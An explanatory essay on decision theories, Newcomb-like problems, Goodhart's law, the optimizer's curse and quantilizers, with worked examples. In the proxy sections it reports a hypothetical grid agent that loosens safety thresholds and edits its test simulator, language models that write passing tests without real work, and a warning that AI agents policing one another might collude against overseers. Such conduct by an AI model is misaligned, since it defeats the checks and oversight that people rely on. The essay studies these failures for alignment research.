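# Proxy failure and Newcomb-like problems as tests of decision theories for advanced agents

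## Decision theories, proxies and predictors

Decision theory studies how an agent, such as a person, a firm or a computer program, should choose given its beliefs and goals. Most theorists agree that the agent should work out what to expect from each option and take the best, but they disagree about how to work out what to expect. In 1969 the philosopher Robert Nozick published Newcomb's problem, in which someone forecasts the agent's choice and sets the payoffs based on that forecast before the agent chooses. Philosophers have argued ever since about how an agent should reason in such cases.

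Another problem is that an agent often cannot measure what it wants, so it has to pursue a measurable proxy, such as test scores in place of learning. If it optimizes the scores hard enough, they tend to stop tracking learning, an effect called Goodhart's law after the economist Charles Goodhart. Theorists use both problems to test decision theories. They describe a case exactly, work out what a given theory recommends, and see how an agent that followed the recommendation would fare.

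### Expected utility

An act is one of the options open to the agent, and an outcome is one of the ways things may turn out. An outcome's utility is a number for how much the agent values it, and its probability is a number between 0 and 1 for how likely the agent thinks it is. The expected utility of an act is the sum of the utilities of the possible outcomes, each multiplied by the outcome's probability under that act.

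Suppose a commuter can drive to work or take the train. Arriving on time is worth 100 to her and arriving late is worth 0. She has a 0.7 probability of arriving on time if she drives and 0.6 if she takes the train. Driving therefore has an expected utility of 0.7 × 100 + 0.3 × 0 = 70, and the train has 60, so she should drive.

The arithmetic is uncontroversial. What people dispute is the phrase "probability under that act". Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, write the sum with a placeholder:

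EU(a) = Σ P(a ↪ o) · U(o)

Here P(a ↪ o) is the probability of outcome o in the hypothetical scenario where the agent does a, and the hooked arrow can stand for more than one kind of "if". They borrow from the philosopher James Joyce the point that the rival theories agree about how to value prospects, and differ only over the standpoint from which the agent should judge its acts. (Some theorists doubt that an agent can attach probabilities to everything it is unsure of. Infra-Bayesianism, for one, is a framework for agents that guard against the worst case over a set of hypotheses.)

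### Conditioning and intervening

Suppose the commuter gets her probabilities from her office's attendance records. Half of all mornings are icy. Her colleagues drive on 80% of the icy mornings, because the walk to the station is slippery, and on 20% of the clear ones. Drivers arrive on time on 90% of clear mornings and 50% of icy ones, while train passengers do so on 80% and 40% respectively. The car is therefore better by ten percentage points in either weather. But most of the driving happens on icy mornings, so in the raw totals drivers are on time only 58% of the time (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.5), against 72% for train passengers (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.4).

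Under evidential decision theory (EDT), an agent chooses the act a that maximises E(U | A = a), the expected value of utility U given that its act A is a. The agent conditions on the act, meaning that it considers only the cases in which A = a. The expected value therefore reflects whatever tends to accompany the act, whether or not the act causes it. A commuter who knows only the records, and who treats her own choice as one more entry in them, calculates an expected utility of 58 for driving and 72 for the train, so she takes the train.

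Under causal decision theory (CDT), she instead maximises E(U | do(A = a)). The "do", computer scientist Judea Pearl's notation, marks an intervention. The agent imagines setting the act to a while everything the act does not cause stays the same. Driving does not cause ice, so half of the mornings are icy whichever way she travels. Her expected utility is 0.5 × 90 + 0.5 × 50 = 70 for the car and 60 for the train, so she drives.

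She would check the weather first. Both theories would then favour the car, by 90 to 80 on a clear morning or 50 to 40 on an icy one, because once she knows the weather, her choice is connected with her punctuality only through the journey itself.

Yudkowsky and Soares use a smaller case to show why causal theorists distrust conditioning. An agent may pick up a $1 bill or a $100 bill, but not both. Given that she picks up the $1, she probably had a good reason, such as a strange man nearby buying $1 bills for $1,000. But if she simply took the $1 instead of the $100, she would be $99 worse off.

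In *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, Sjölander (2026) spells out the intervention in equations. Each variable has an equation that computes it from its causes. Intervening on the act means deleting its equation, substituting the chosen value wherever the act appears in the other equations, and recomputing. He writes the result as E(U(a)), which equals E(U | do(A = a)). He also objects, with some justification, that the literature blurs the agent's model of the world with the world. The expectations in both formulas are computed from the agent's model, which may be wrong. A poor result can therefore come from a poor model rather than a poor theory, which is why Yudkowsky and Soares compare theories only in situations that the agents understand correctly.

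### Choosing an output or a policy

In both formulas, the agent chooses a physical act. Yudkowsky and Soares proposed functional decision theory (FDT), in which the agent chooses the output of its decision procedure, wherever anyone runs or predicts that procedure. They treat the procedure as a mathematical function that takes beliefs, goals and observations as inputs and returns an act. Two working calculators give the same answer to 6288 + 1048, though neither causes the other to do so. Similarly, a copy of the agent, or an accurate model of the agent in somebody's head, gives the same answer as the agent.

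Their name for this tie is subjunctive dependence, and they treat causal dependence as a special case of it. A mere coincidence does not qualify. If a calculator in Paris and another in Tokyo both happen to be pink, then buying a green one in Paris would have left the one in Tokyo pink. An FDT agent weighs an act by supposing that its function returns that act, letting everything that depends on the function change to match, and holding the rest fixed. It maximises

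E(U | do(FDT(P, G, x) = a))

where P stands for the agent's beliefs, x for its observations, and G for a map of what depends on what, logical dependence included.

That map is the theory's main weakness. A function's answer is logically necessary, so supposing that it returned a different one means supposing a contradiction, and nobody has a settled method for working out what would follow. Yudkowsky and Soares concede this and call it perhaps the largest open problem in the study of their theory, though they find it somewhat encouraging that mathematicians can reason about unproved conjectures without much difficulty. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz asks why they need a mathematical falsehood, when the agent could instead suppose "I am the kind of agent who chooses a in this problem", which is an ordinary claim about the world that might be true or false.

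Wei Dai had proposed a close relative, updateless decision theory (UDT), in 2009. *Towards a New Decision Theory* asks the reader to imagine being an AI that can read its own source code S. The AI receives an input X, a string containing all its memories and sensory data, and must choose an output Y. The world is a program, or one of several candidate programs, that runs S somewhere inside it. The AI chooses the Y for which those programs run as it most prefers. Dai's algorithm has no separate step of Bayesian updating, in which an agent rules out possibilities inconsistent with its observations and rescales the probabilities of the rest. Programs that the AI's output cannot affect simply have no bearing on the choice.

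In that first version, the agent chooses one output for the one input it has received. *UDT1.01 The Story So Far* recounts that Dai had assumed a good overall strategy would result from good single outputs, and then found an apparent counterexample. The difficulty appears when two copies of an agent, labelled 1 and 2, win a prize only if they press different buttons. Each copy, reasoning about its own press, may choose the same button for the same reasons. An agent that chooses a whole rule, with an output for each input, can choose "1 presses left, 2 presses right".

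Dai's revision has the agent choose such a rule, or policy: a function f that gives an output for every possible input. McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, writes out the quantity it maximises as follows, with a slight change of letters:

EU(f) = Σ M(f, h) · U(h)

The sum runs over the histories h that the world programs might produce, and M(f, h) is the agent's estimate of the probability of h if the agent follows f. The formula does not include any input. The agent chooses the best policy by its prior beliefs, then looks up what that policy prescribes for the input it receives. LessWrong's *Updateless Decision Theory* also defines the theory as following the policy that is best by the agent's prior beliefs.

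### The theories on one graph

A causal graph has a node for each variable and an arrow from each cause to its effects. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli, 2023) compares the theories using mechanised causal graphs, which *Reasoning about Causality in Games* (2023) describes for games with several players. These graphs give each ordinary variable an extra parent, its mechanism, which determines how the variable responds to its other causes. A decision's mechanism is the agent's decision rule, which is the same as its policy when there is only one decision to make.

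A predictor is anything in the environment that forecasts the agent's choice and acts on the forecast. When the diagram includes one, the decision D and the prediction P each have an arrow to the utility U, since the payoff depends on both, but there is no arrow between D and P. The rule R has an arrow to D. It also has an arrow to the mechanism behind P, because an accurate forecast has to depend on what sort of agent this is.

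An EDT agent conditions on its act D, which is evidence about the rule R and therefore about the prediction P, which affects U. A CDT agent intervenes on D, which cuts the arrow from R to D. The act is then no longer evidence about the rule or the prediction, so the agent counts only the act's direct effect on U. An FDT agent intervenes on R itself, which changes both D and P, and through them U.

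| Theory | What the agent chooses | What varies with the choice | Does the agent first condition on its observations? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EDT | An act | Everything the act is evidence for | Yes |
| CDT | An act | Only what the act causes | Yes |
| FDT | The output of its decision procedure | Every run and every prediction of the procedure | No |
| UDT | A policy | Every run and every prediction of the policy | No |

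MacDermott and colleagues use the graphs to separate two ways in which FDT differs from CDT. An FDT agent selects a rule without conditioning on what it has seen, a property they call updatelessness. It also uses logical rather than physical causation. For example, when two machines compile the same source code, tampering with the result on one has no physical effect on the other, but if the code itself compiled differently, the result would change on both. They combine the choice of whether to update with the choice of conditioning, intervening physically or intervening logically, which gives six theories, including updateless versions of EDT and CDT. They suggest that updateless EDT is probably an adequate substitute for FDT, since it needs no logical causation and seems to differ from FDT only on problems that some philosophers regard as badly defined.

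FDT and UDT are less distinct than they appear in the table. The formula that Yudkowsky and Soares published selects an output only for the current observation, although they prefer a version that selects whole policies. MacDermott and colleagues treat FDT as selecting a whole policy. On that reading, it is hard to say how FDT differs from UDT, because nobody has defined either theory precisely enough to compare them.

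The theories also differ in the evidence an agent would need before using them. For EDT, the agent could record how similar agents fared when they faced the same decision. For CDT, it would want a randomised experiment that assigned acts in a way no predictor could have foreseen. Nobody can yet describe, even in principle, an experiment that would provide the evidence needed for FDT.

### Goals and proxies

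All of these formulas take U as given, but the U that someone supplies is usually a proxy, a measurable quantity that the agent optimises in place of what is really wanted (the goal). *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) argues that the objective on which developers train an AI system is at best a proxy.

Writing about monetary policy in 1975, Goodhart observed that a pattern in the data "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it" by people who want to use it for control. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) points out that Marilyn Strathern generalised this into the better-known wording: a measure that becomes a target ceases to be a good measure.

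Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, turn the remark into a simple model. The goal gives every possible state of the world a value. A regulator cannot act on those values directly, so it scores the states by a proxy and admits only those that score above some threshold. A Goodhart effect occurs when this optimisation makes the statistical relationship between goal and proxy collapse. They distinguish four types:

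- Regressional: the proxy equals the goal plus noise, so selecting for high scores also selects for noise.
- Extremal: the highest scores occur in conditions unlike those in which anyone observed the relationship.
- Causal: the regulator's own intervention breaks the connection between proxy and goal.
- Adversarial: another agent, with goals of its own, breaks or exploits the connection.

The types often occur together, and every inexact measure is subject to the regressional one. *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (2026) still uses this division. It interprets later research as consistently finding that the gap between proxy and goal widens with optimisation pressure, and that the fault lies in the proxy, whatever the optimiser intends. Manheim and Garrabrant think the problem is especially serious for AI because AI applies more optimising power to whatever proxy it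 has.

Causal Goodhart involves the same confusion as the example of the commuter and the ice. Pupils with high grades have usually learned more, so E(learning | grade is high) is large. A teacher who changes the grades in the register is intervening, and E(learning | do(grade is high)) is no larger than expected learning was before the change. An agent that confuses these two quantities may rewrite the register in order to educate the pupils, so the choice of decision theory could matter here. But if the grade has replaced U in the formula, so that the agent wants high grades for their own sake, none of the four theories offers any protection, because each maximises whatever utility function it is given.

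### Newcomb-like problems as tests

In a Newcomb-like problem, an agent's choice correlates with the outcome by a route other than the choice's physical effects. Arbital's *Newcomblike decision problems* gives three examples: somebody is predicting the agent, the agent is dealing with someone very similar to itself, or people with different genes behave differently. The class therefore includes problems without a predictor, such as the smoking lesion, in which a hidden medical condition causes both a love of smoking and cancer. Arbital suggests voting as the most realistic case, since a large electorate probably contains people who think much as a given voter does, and her decision to turn out is some evidence about theirs.

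Most of these problems sound contrived, and they have to be. Yudkowsky and Soares show that if every correlation between the act and the rest of the world comes from what the act causes (leaving aside the act's dependence on the agent's own procedure), then

E(U | A = a) = E(U | do(A = a)) = E(U | do(FDT(P, G) = a))

and the three theories rank the acts identically. The commuter who has looked out of the window is in this position, and so are most people on most days. Ordinary decisions, however many of them one collects, cannot tell the theories apart. A theorist who wants to compare them has to add a correlation that the act does not cause, and a reliable predictor is a clean way of adding one.

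A test can also be designed so that a bad theory does well on it. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine an agent that always takes whichever act comes first in the alphabet. It will do very well if a predictor rewards exactly the agents who follow that rule. Some causal theorists say that Newcomb's problem is rigged against rational agents in the same way. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that a problem is unfair when it rewards agents for how they reach a decision, and that Newcomb's predictor responds only to which decision they reach. That seems right, but it leaves open what counts as doing well. Sjölander objects that writers on several sides claim one theory beats another without stating any measure of performance. He proposes measuring the average utility in a population if a policy-maker could get everyone to follow the theory, and allows that a different point of view would call for a different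 measure.

The test must also be possible. No predictor can be accurate about an agent that sees the forecast of its act and does the opposite, so a scenario that stipulates an accurate predictor for such an agent contradicts itself. MacDermott and colleagues avoid this by making the prediction depend on the agent's rule rather than on its act. For example, the predictor forecasts what the agent would do on seeing one particular forecast, which has an answer even if the agent does the opposite of whatever forecast it sees.

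### Copies, inspection and repeated runs

People rarely meet an exact copy of themselves, or anyone who can predict them without error. But as MacDermott and colleagues note, an AI system has source code, or learned numerical weights, that other agents could duplicate or inspect.

Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, observe that AI agents acting for different users already often run on the same language model, partly because users pick from the same few leading ones. Game theorists normally assume that separate players decide independently, but that assumption looks doubtful for such agents. Exact copies are still rare, since they would need the same model at the same numerical precision, with the same surrounding software and the same instructions. Partial matches are more likely, such as two agents that have given the same responses 95% of the time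 in extensive outside tests. Kundu and colleagues admit that it is not entirely clear how much one such agent should infer about the other from its own choice.

Someone who holds a copy of a program can also forecast its choice by running it. *When to take one box, when to take two* (2026) considers a chooser who knows that the predictor works by simulating the chooser's thoughts, and who may therefore be the simulation. The choice made in the simulation causally determines what the predictor sets out for the real chooser. Even a strict causal theorist then has a reason to care about the prediction, if the simulated chooser wants the real one to do well. A chooser who cares only about its own fate should decide as if it were the real one. Partly for this reason, the right choice for an AI may differ from the right choice for a human in the same problem.

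*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) goes further and holds that CDT suits only agents that stand outside the system they are modelling. It argues that an agent's decision is a process inside the world, so an agent that ignores the evidence its choice gives about the behaviour of similar agents will predict the world less well. A causal theorist can answer that predicting what accompanies an act differs from knowing what the act causes, as in the example of the icy mornings.

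The dispute matters in practice because several proposals for keeping powerful AI systems safe have agents police one another, in the hope that each will find it best to act against the others. MacDermott and colleagues warn that agents following some decision theories could instead cooperate against their overseers for mutual benefit.

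## Choosing the option with the highest estimate

An agent that takes the option with the highest estimate should expect to be disappointed, even if every estimate is unbiased and nobody is predicting the agent. Suppose a firm can fund one of three projects, all worth exactly zero. An analyst estimates each project's value with an independent, normally distributed error that has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so if the firm funds the project with the highest estimate, the project will be worth 0.85 less than estimated, on average.

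The decision analysts James Smith and Robert Winkler named this the optimizer's curse in 2006. It weakens as the projects' true values move apart, because a much better project usually gets the highest estimate without a lucky error. *Correction to: "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) fixed a mistake in their simulation that had made the curse seem to weaken faster than it does. If the true values are one unit apart, the firm picks the best project 73% of the time and still overestimates its choice by 0.54 on average, not 0.22 as first reported. At two units apart, it picks the best project 92% of the time and overestimates by 0.21, not 0.05.

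Regressional Goodhart is the same effect, with a proxy score in place of the analyst's estimate.

### What a score of 3 is worth

Let V be the goal and U, as before, the quantity the agent maximises. Suppose that V is normally distributed (a bell curve) across the options, with mean 0 and variance 1. The proxy is U = V + E, where the noise E has the same distribution as V and is independent of it.

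Now take an option that scores 3. V and E follow the same distribution and here they add up to 3, so by symmetry each has an expected value of 1.5. More generally,

E(V | U = u) = u · Var(V) / (Var(V) + Var(E))

and the noisier the proxy, the more the agent should shrink the score. The chance that this option is really worth 3 or more is under 2%.

Searching through more options widens the gap between the top option's score and its true value. The top scorer out of 10 options scores 2.18 on average and is worth 1.09, while the top scorer out of 1,000 scores 4.58 and is worth 2.29. The agent overestimates by more but chooses a better option, so with noise of this kind it should keep searching as long as searching takes few resources.

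An agent that replaces each score u with u/2 is using a Bayes estimate, which combines the score with a prior (the agent's beliefs about V before it saw the score). On average, this agent gets what it expects, but its choice doesn't improve because halving every score leaves their order unchanged. A Bayes estimate changes the choice only when some scores are more reliable than others. For example, if one option scores 3 with a noise variance of 1, and another scores 2 with a noise variance of 0.25, their Bayes estimates are 3/2 = 1.5 and 2/1.25 = 1.6, so the agent should choose the option with the lower score.

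The correction depends on the agent's prior. Suppose the agent believes that V has a variance of 1 when the true variance is 0.25. It expects 1.5 from the option that scores 3, but such options are worth only 0.6 on average, so even the corrected estimate is far too high.

One way to avoid relying on a prior is to measure every option twice, choose by one measurement and estimate the winner's value from the other. This works if the errors in the two measurements are independent, but not if both measurements come from a model with the same flaw. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) constructs a case with randomly assigned treatments, separate samples for choosing and checking, and a fitted model that is accurate and well calibrated on the historical data. But the model has the wrong form, and optimising over treatments favours those it overestimates where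 data are sparse. The predicted outcome can be arbitrarily large even though the chosen treatment achieves nothing.

### When the highest scores come from unfamiliar conditions

That last case is an example of extremal Goodhart, because the optimisation leads to conditions that the data barely cover. Height is a simpler example. It correlates with basketball ability, but Robert Wadlow, the tallest person on record at 2.72 metres, needed leg braces to walk.

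Limits on what is possible can produce the effect even when the relationship between goal and proxy never changes. Suppose the proxy U and the goal V are each N(0, 1) with a correlation of 0.8, except that no option can lie outside the circle U² + V² = 25. Among options with moderate scores, the expected V rises with U, peaking at about 2.7 when U is near 3.7. Beyond that, the circle leaves less room for V, and the expected V falls to about 0.9 at U = 4.9. At U = 5, the highest possible score, V is exactly 0. A few hundred samples would show a strong correlation and almost no sign of the limit.

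A perfect Bayesian would also handle this case, by giving the edge its proper probability in advance. But this requires a much better prior than the regressional case did, because the prior has to be right about conditions that nobody has observed, and the agent has in effect searched for the options that the prior overrates most.

### How the tails decide

Whether harder optimisation helps depends largely on how often the goal and the proxy's error take extreme values. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, model the proxy as the goal plus an error. They represent stronger optimisation by keeping only the options whose proxy score is above a threshold m, and raising m. They then track the goal's average value and its correlation with the proxy among the remaining options.

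A distribution has a light tail if extreme values become rare very quickly, as in the normal distribution, and a heavy tail if they become rare slowly, as in the distribution of wealth. The table combines their results with the earlier results they summarise.

| Tail of the goal | Tail of the error | What happens as the bar rises |
|---|---|---|
| Light | Light | Benign: the goal keeps rising, but its correlation with the proxy goes to zero |
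| Heavy | Light | No Goodhart effect: the goal rises towards its maximum and the proxy stays informative |
| Light | Heavy, independent of the goal | Weak: the goal stays below a ceiling |
| Light | Heavy, with large errors on poor options | Strong: the goal falls to its minimum |
| Heavy | Heavy | It depends on how the two tails compare |

For a normally distributed goal and error, the average goal above the bar approaches

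m · (a + c) / (a + b + 2c)

where a is the variance of the goal, b the variance of the error and c their covariance. With a = b = 1 and c = 0 this is m/2, in line with the option that scored 3 and was worth 1.5. The correlation above the bar, in the same case, shrinks roughly as √2/m, so at a bar of 10 it is about 0.14. Every remaining option is then very good, and ranking them by the proxy is little better than guessing.

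Light tails alone don't make optimisation safe. Majka and El-Mhamdi assume that the goal varies more than the error (a > b), which guarantees that a + c is positive. If the error varies more and has a strong negative correlation with the goal, the formula can turn negative. With a = 1, b = 4 and c = −1.5, the average goal is −m/4, which falls as the bar rises.

If the error is heavy-tailed and independent of the goal, a very high score almost always comes from one enormous error. Since that error is unrelated to the goal, the options above a high bar are on average no better than options picked at random. The strong case in the table is a single worked example, in which large errors tend to fall on low-value options. With one choice of parameters, the average value of options above a bar m shrinks like 1/m², so at a bar of 10 it is about 0.01, compared with 1 for an option picked at random.

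*Take Goodhart Seriously* infers from such results that the strong case is plausibly the default for general-purpose AI systems, and that developers cannot find the breaking point in advance. The claim about the breaking point is well supported, because extreme scores are rare in any data collected before optimisation starts. The claim about the default seems too strong, because not knowing the shape of a tail is a reason for caution but doesn't make the worst shape the most likely. Majka and El-Mhamdi themselves call for empirical work on which real applications have heavy-tailed proxies.

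### How much a safe proxy would have to contain

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) focuses on how much a designer would have to tell a very capable agent to make it safe, rather than on tails. In its model, each possible outcome has a true reward between −1 and 1. The agent receives a proxy reward, learns everything about its environment, and follows the policy with the highest expected proxy reward.

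They define catastrophe using two baselines. The first, the contemporary value, is the best that a policy can achieve without any information about the environment or the true reward, and it represents the designer's position before any AI arrives. For example, a robot running an untrained neural network falls over and does little good or harm. The second, the primordial value, is the best expected result of competently pursuing an uninformed reward function. A superintelligent robot that maximised a randomly generated reward function, for example, might rearrange the whole world into something nobody wanted. They take the primordial value to be close to zero and far below the contemporary value. They then set a safety threshold T between the two and call anything below it catastrophic.

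Their main theorem gives the least information that a proxy must carry if the agent is to stay above the threshold. With a change of letters, it is

I ≥ (1/p) · KL(T, B)

where I is the number of bits of information that the proxy contains about the true reward. B is the primordial value plus half of the standard deviation of the reward in that scenario. KL(T, B) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how different a coin that lands heads with probability T is from one that does so with probability B. To find p, take the probability with which a fully informed agent could bring about a given outcome, average it over the environments the agent might face, and use the outcome for which this average is highest.

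The factor 1/p arises because the designer has to write the proxy before anyone knows which outcomes will be attainable. In the simplest version of the proof, the outcomes fall into 1/p groups, and only one group turns out to be attainable. The proxy must therefore identify a safe outcome in each group.

Suppose T is 0.5 and B is 0.001, so the divergence is about 4 bits. If no outcome is attainable with an average probability above one in a billion, the proxy needs at least 4 billion bits, or half a gigabyte, which is a lot to specify but feasible. The bound makes specifying the proxy infeasible only if safe outcomes are far rarer, or particular outcomes far less attainable, than in this example. Marklund and colleagues think realistic cases are like that. They consider a coding agent that maintains the software for an energy grid, where an outcome is the complete record of future prompts,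 data and logs. Specifying one such record might take terabytes, and the contingency plan might need millions or billions of them.

They also describe how the grid might fail. The proxy rewards few outages and code that passes periodic simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, which occur when a sensor reading crosses a safety threshold, so the agent loosens the thresholds. It then edits the simulator so that the code still passes. A designer who thought of this could forbid it, but could not list every other strategy of the same kind.

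The theorem's most questionable assumption is that the rewards of different outcomes are independent, so that learning that a blackout on Monday is bad tells the agent nothing about a blackout on Tuesday. Marklund and colleagues relax this by sorting outcomes into known groups that share a reward. The bound keeps its form, but p now refers to reaching any member of a group. They argue that 1/p would stay large, because similar outcomes tend to be attainable in the same circumstances. That holds for narrow groups, but a broad group such as "the lights stay on and nobody is hurt" includes outcomes attainable in very different circumstances. A capable agent could nearly always reach one of them, which would bring 1/p close to 1. The theorem's force therefore depends on how broadly human preferences group outcomes, which can't be determined by mathematics alone.

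The theorem also applies only to rewards that depend solely on outcomes and that the designer fixes in advance. It would not cover an agent that kept asking about the designer's preferences, and it might not cover a system that developers trained for a limited time and then froze.

The result is more hopeful for agents of limited capability. Marklund and colleagues subtract a penalty from the agent's objective for departing from the best uninformed policies, and multiply the proxy reward by a number λ that represents optimisation pressure. They prove that for any information budget, however small, some proxy within the budget and some λ above zero together beat the contemporary value. The only real condition is that the best uninformed policies, which look equally good in advance, sometimes differ in how well they turn out. They call this Goldilocks' Law. Developers already limit pressure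 in roughly this way when they penalise a language model for drifting from its pretrained version, or stop training early. But the proof gives no way to find a suitable λ for a particular proxy.

### How wrong a proxy can be and still pass

Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026), in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, prove a weaker result without assuming that rewards are independent. In their setting, researchers test whether an agent's values are close enough to human values, and deploy it if they are. Cross and colleagues ask whether a catastrophic proxy could pass this test. A proxy is catastrophic if human value falls to its minimum as optimisation increases without limit, whatever method of optimisation the agent uses.

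One of their examples is a railway junction with two trains and two switches, which gives four possible states. People assign a value of 0.9 to the state in which both trains go straight, 0.7 and 0.4 to the states in which only one turns, and 0 to the state in which both turn and crash. A proxy that agrees on the first three states but gives the crash a value of 1 is wrong about a quarter of the states, and an agent that maximises it will cause the crash. In general, if people rate no state as perfect, a catastrophic proxy can pass any test that tolerates an error in even one state. With ten switches there would be 1,024 states, so the researchers would need a disagreement rate below 1 in 1,024, which means no disagreement at all. They can tolerate more disagreement if people consider many states perfect, because a catastrophic proxy would have to misjudge every one of them.

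No test of this kind is strict enough in a continuous world. Adding a very thin spike to the human value function at the worst state produces a function that agrees with the original almost everywhere but has its maximum at the worst state.

The result that seems closest to practice concerns an agent that values everything people value but weighs it differently. A restaurant agent, for example, values both the number of meals it serves and its customers' satisfaction, but with a fixed budget it has to trade one against the other. A proxy can increase with both quantities and still be highest where the agent has given up all customer satisfaction to serve more meals. Cross and colleagues show that maximizing a proxy of this type can reduce human value to a given level exactly when some efficient trade-off (one where neither quantity can rise without the other falling) is worth that little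 to people.

These results show that bad proxies exist, but not that training is likely to produce them. Cross and colleagues say this explicitly and concede that the thin spike isn't a natural function to learn. Estimating the danger would require a probability distribution over the proxies that training produces, and nobody has one.

### Sampling from the top fraction

Cross and colleagues recommend designs that limit optimisation, and quantilizers are their main example. Jessica Taylor proposed quantilizers while at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies AI alignment. The designer supplies a trusted distribution over actions, such as the probability that a human would take each one. The agent ranks the actions by expected utility, keeps the top fraction q of the distribution, and picks one at random from that fraction, in proportion to the trusted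 probabilities. A quantilizer with q = 1 imitates the trusted distribution, and it becomes a maximiser in the limit as q approaches 0.

The safety guarantee takes only a few lines to derive. Let D(a) be the trusted probability of action a, and let c(a) be its cost, the amount by which the proxy overstates the action's true value. Assume that costs are never negative, and that the expected cost under the trusted distribution is at most e:

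Σ D(a) · c(a) ≤ e

The quantilizer discards the actions outside the top fraction and scales up the probabilities of the rest until they sum to 1. The actions it keeps had a total probability of q, so it multiplies their probabilities by at most 1/q. If Q(a) is the new probability, then Q(a) ≤ D(a)/q for every action, and therefore

Σ Q(a) · c(a) ≤ (1/q) · Σ D(a) · c(a) ≤ e/q

The designer doesn't need to know which actions are harmful. According to MIRI's *New paper* (2015), sampling from the top 10% causes at most 10 times as much expected harm as following the trusted distribution, and sampling from the top 1% causes at most 100 times as much.

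Suppose there are 1,000 actions, equally likely under the trusted distribution, and one of them does 1,000 units of hidden harm, so that e = 1. Suppose the flaw in the proxy that hides this harm also gives the action the highest score. A maximiser always takes it and does 1,000 units of harm. A quantilizer that samples from the top 10% takes it one time in 100, so it does 10 units of harm on average. Sampling from the top 1% raises the average to 100. Both averages equal e/q, so no better bound is possible without further assumptions.

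Caution also lowers the average value of the chosen option. In the earlier example with normal noise, an option from the top 10% by score is worth 1.24 on average, and one from the top 1% is worth 1.88. Moving from 10% to 1% therefore gains 0.64 but raises the worst-case cost tenfold. A designer who can tolerate an expected cost of k would set q = e/k.

*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) shows that the quantilizer's guarantee disappears if the proxy can also understate an action's value without limit. The average error under the trusted distribution can then be small only because one badly underrated action offsets many overrated ones, and the quantilizer may leave that action out. In this setting, only pure imitation carries a guarantee.

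Carey also ran experiments on three simulated tasks in which the proxy differed from the true score. In one, the proxy rewarded a hopping robot for leaning forward, and the reinforcement learning agent leaned forward and fell over. The optimisers gamed the proxy in all three tasks, and the quantilizers outperformed them. With q = 0.01, the quantilizers clearly beat plain imitation of the human demonstrations on the hopping task but did somewhat worse than imitation on the other two, including a pinball game that was the only task where the theoretical guarantee applied. Carey's quantilizers had to learn the trusted distribution from a limited number of recordings, which adds errors that the theory leaves out. Still, this evidence suggests that most of the protection came from imitation rather than optimising.

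The hardest practical question is where to get the trusted distribution. Human behaviour is the obvious source, but someone still has to estimate e from records in which a rare disaster may never appear. The top 1% of human actions may also contain nothing useful for a problem no human has solved. MIRI adds that ordinary quantilizers do poorly in repeated games. One reason may be that an agent that samples afresh from the top 10% at each of ten steps can make a particular sequence of actions up to 10 billion times as likely as it is under the trusted distribution.

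It is also unclear whether a quantilizer would remain one. The rule gives the agent no reason to pass it on to its successors, so a quantilizer that can modify itself or build other agents might build a maximiser, since that would score very well. MIRI argues that a quantilizer will avoid delegating to a maximiser if such delegation is very unlikely under its trusted distribution. That is reasonable when the condition holds, but engineers write optimisation programs every day, and a distribution based on their behaviour would include this.

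### Why this failure does not separate the theories

Suppose an agent sees the scores of ten options and takes one. Nobody has predicted its choice, and the choice affects the outcome only by determining which option the agent gets. EDT, CDT and FDT agree on ordinary decisions like this one. Whichever theory it follows, an agent that mistakes the score for the value will expect 3 from an option that scores 3, but will get 1.5 on average. If it uses a correct Bayes estimate instead, it will expect 1.5.

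UDT doesn't escape either. Before seeing any scores, a UDT agent with a correct prior would evaluate the policy "take the highest scorer" and foresee that it earns 1.09 on average. A CDT agent that updates correctly on the scores would follow the same policy and earn the same amount. With a bad prior, both would be wrong in the same way. (The theories may come apart under causal Goodhart, as in the case of the teacher who changes the grades.)

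To avoid this failure, an agent has to change something that the four theories share. It can improve its estimates, with a more trustworthy prior or a proxy that tracks the goal more closely. Or it can stop choosing the option with the highest estimate, as a quantilizer or an agent that maximises its worst-case outcome does. A quantilizer still ranks actions by expected utility, so it needs a decision theory to calculate that utility. A designer could use any of the four, but the choice between them would matter again if the agent faced a predictor.

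## Correlations that an action does not cause

Causal Goodhart often arises because the proxy and the goal have a common cause, so an agent can raise the proxy without affecting the goal. Careful programmers write more tests and better code, so well-tested code tends to be good. But *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (2026) points out that a language model can write passing tests without any of the development effort that made tests a sign of good code. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of the difficulties facing agents that are part of the world they act on, gives the simpler example of someone carrying an umbrella to try to make it rain.

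Critics of EDT use the same structure, with the agent's own act in place of the proxy. In the smoking lesion problem, smoking is harmless, but a hidden lesion makes people more likely to smoke and to get cancer. Suppose 20% of people have the lesion. Of those who have it, 90% smoke and 50% get cancer. Of those who don't, 10% smoke and 1% get cancer. Smoking adds 1 to the agent's utility and cancer subtracts 100.

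An EDT agent asks what her act would tell her about the lesion. Smokers make up 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 26% of the population, so

P(lesion | smoke) = 0.18 / 0.26 ≈ 0.69
P(lesion | abstain) = 0.02 / 0.74 ≈ 0.03

This gives her a cancer risk of about 0.349 if she smokes and 0.023 if she abstains. Her expected utility is 1 − 34.9 = −33.9 for smoking and −2.3 for abstaining, so she abstains.

A CDT agent holds the lesion fixed. Her cancer risk is 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.01 = 0.108 whether or not she smokes. She expects −9.8 from smoking and −10.8 from abstaining, so she smokes and is better off by 1.

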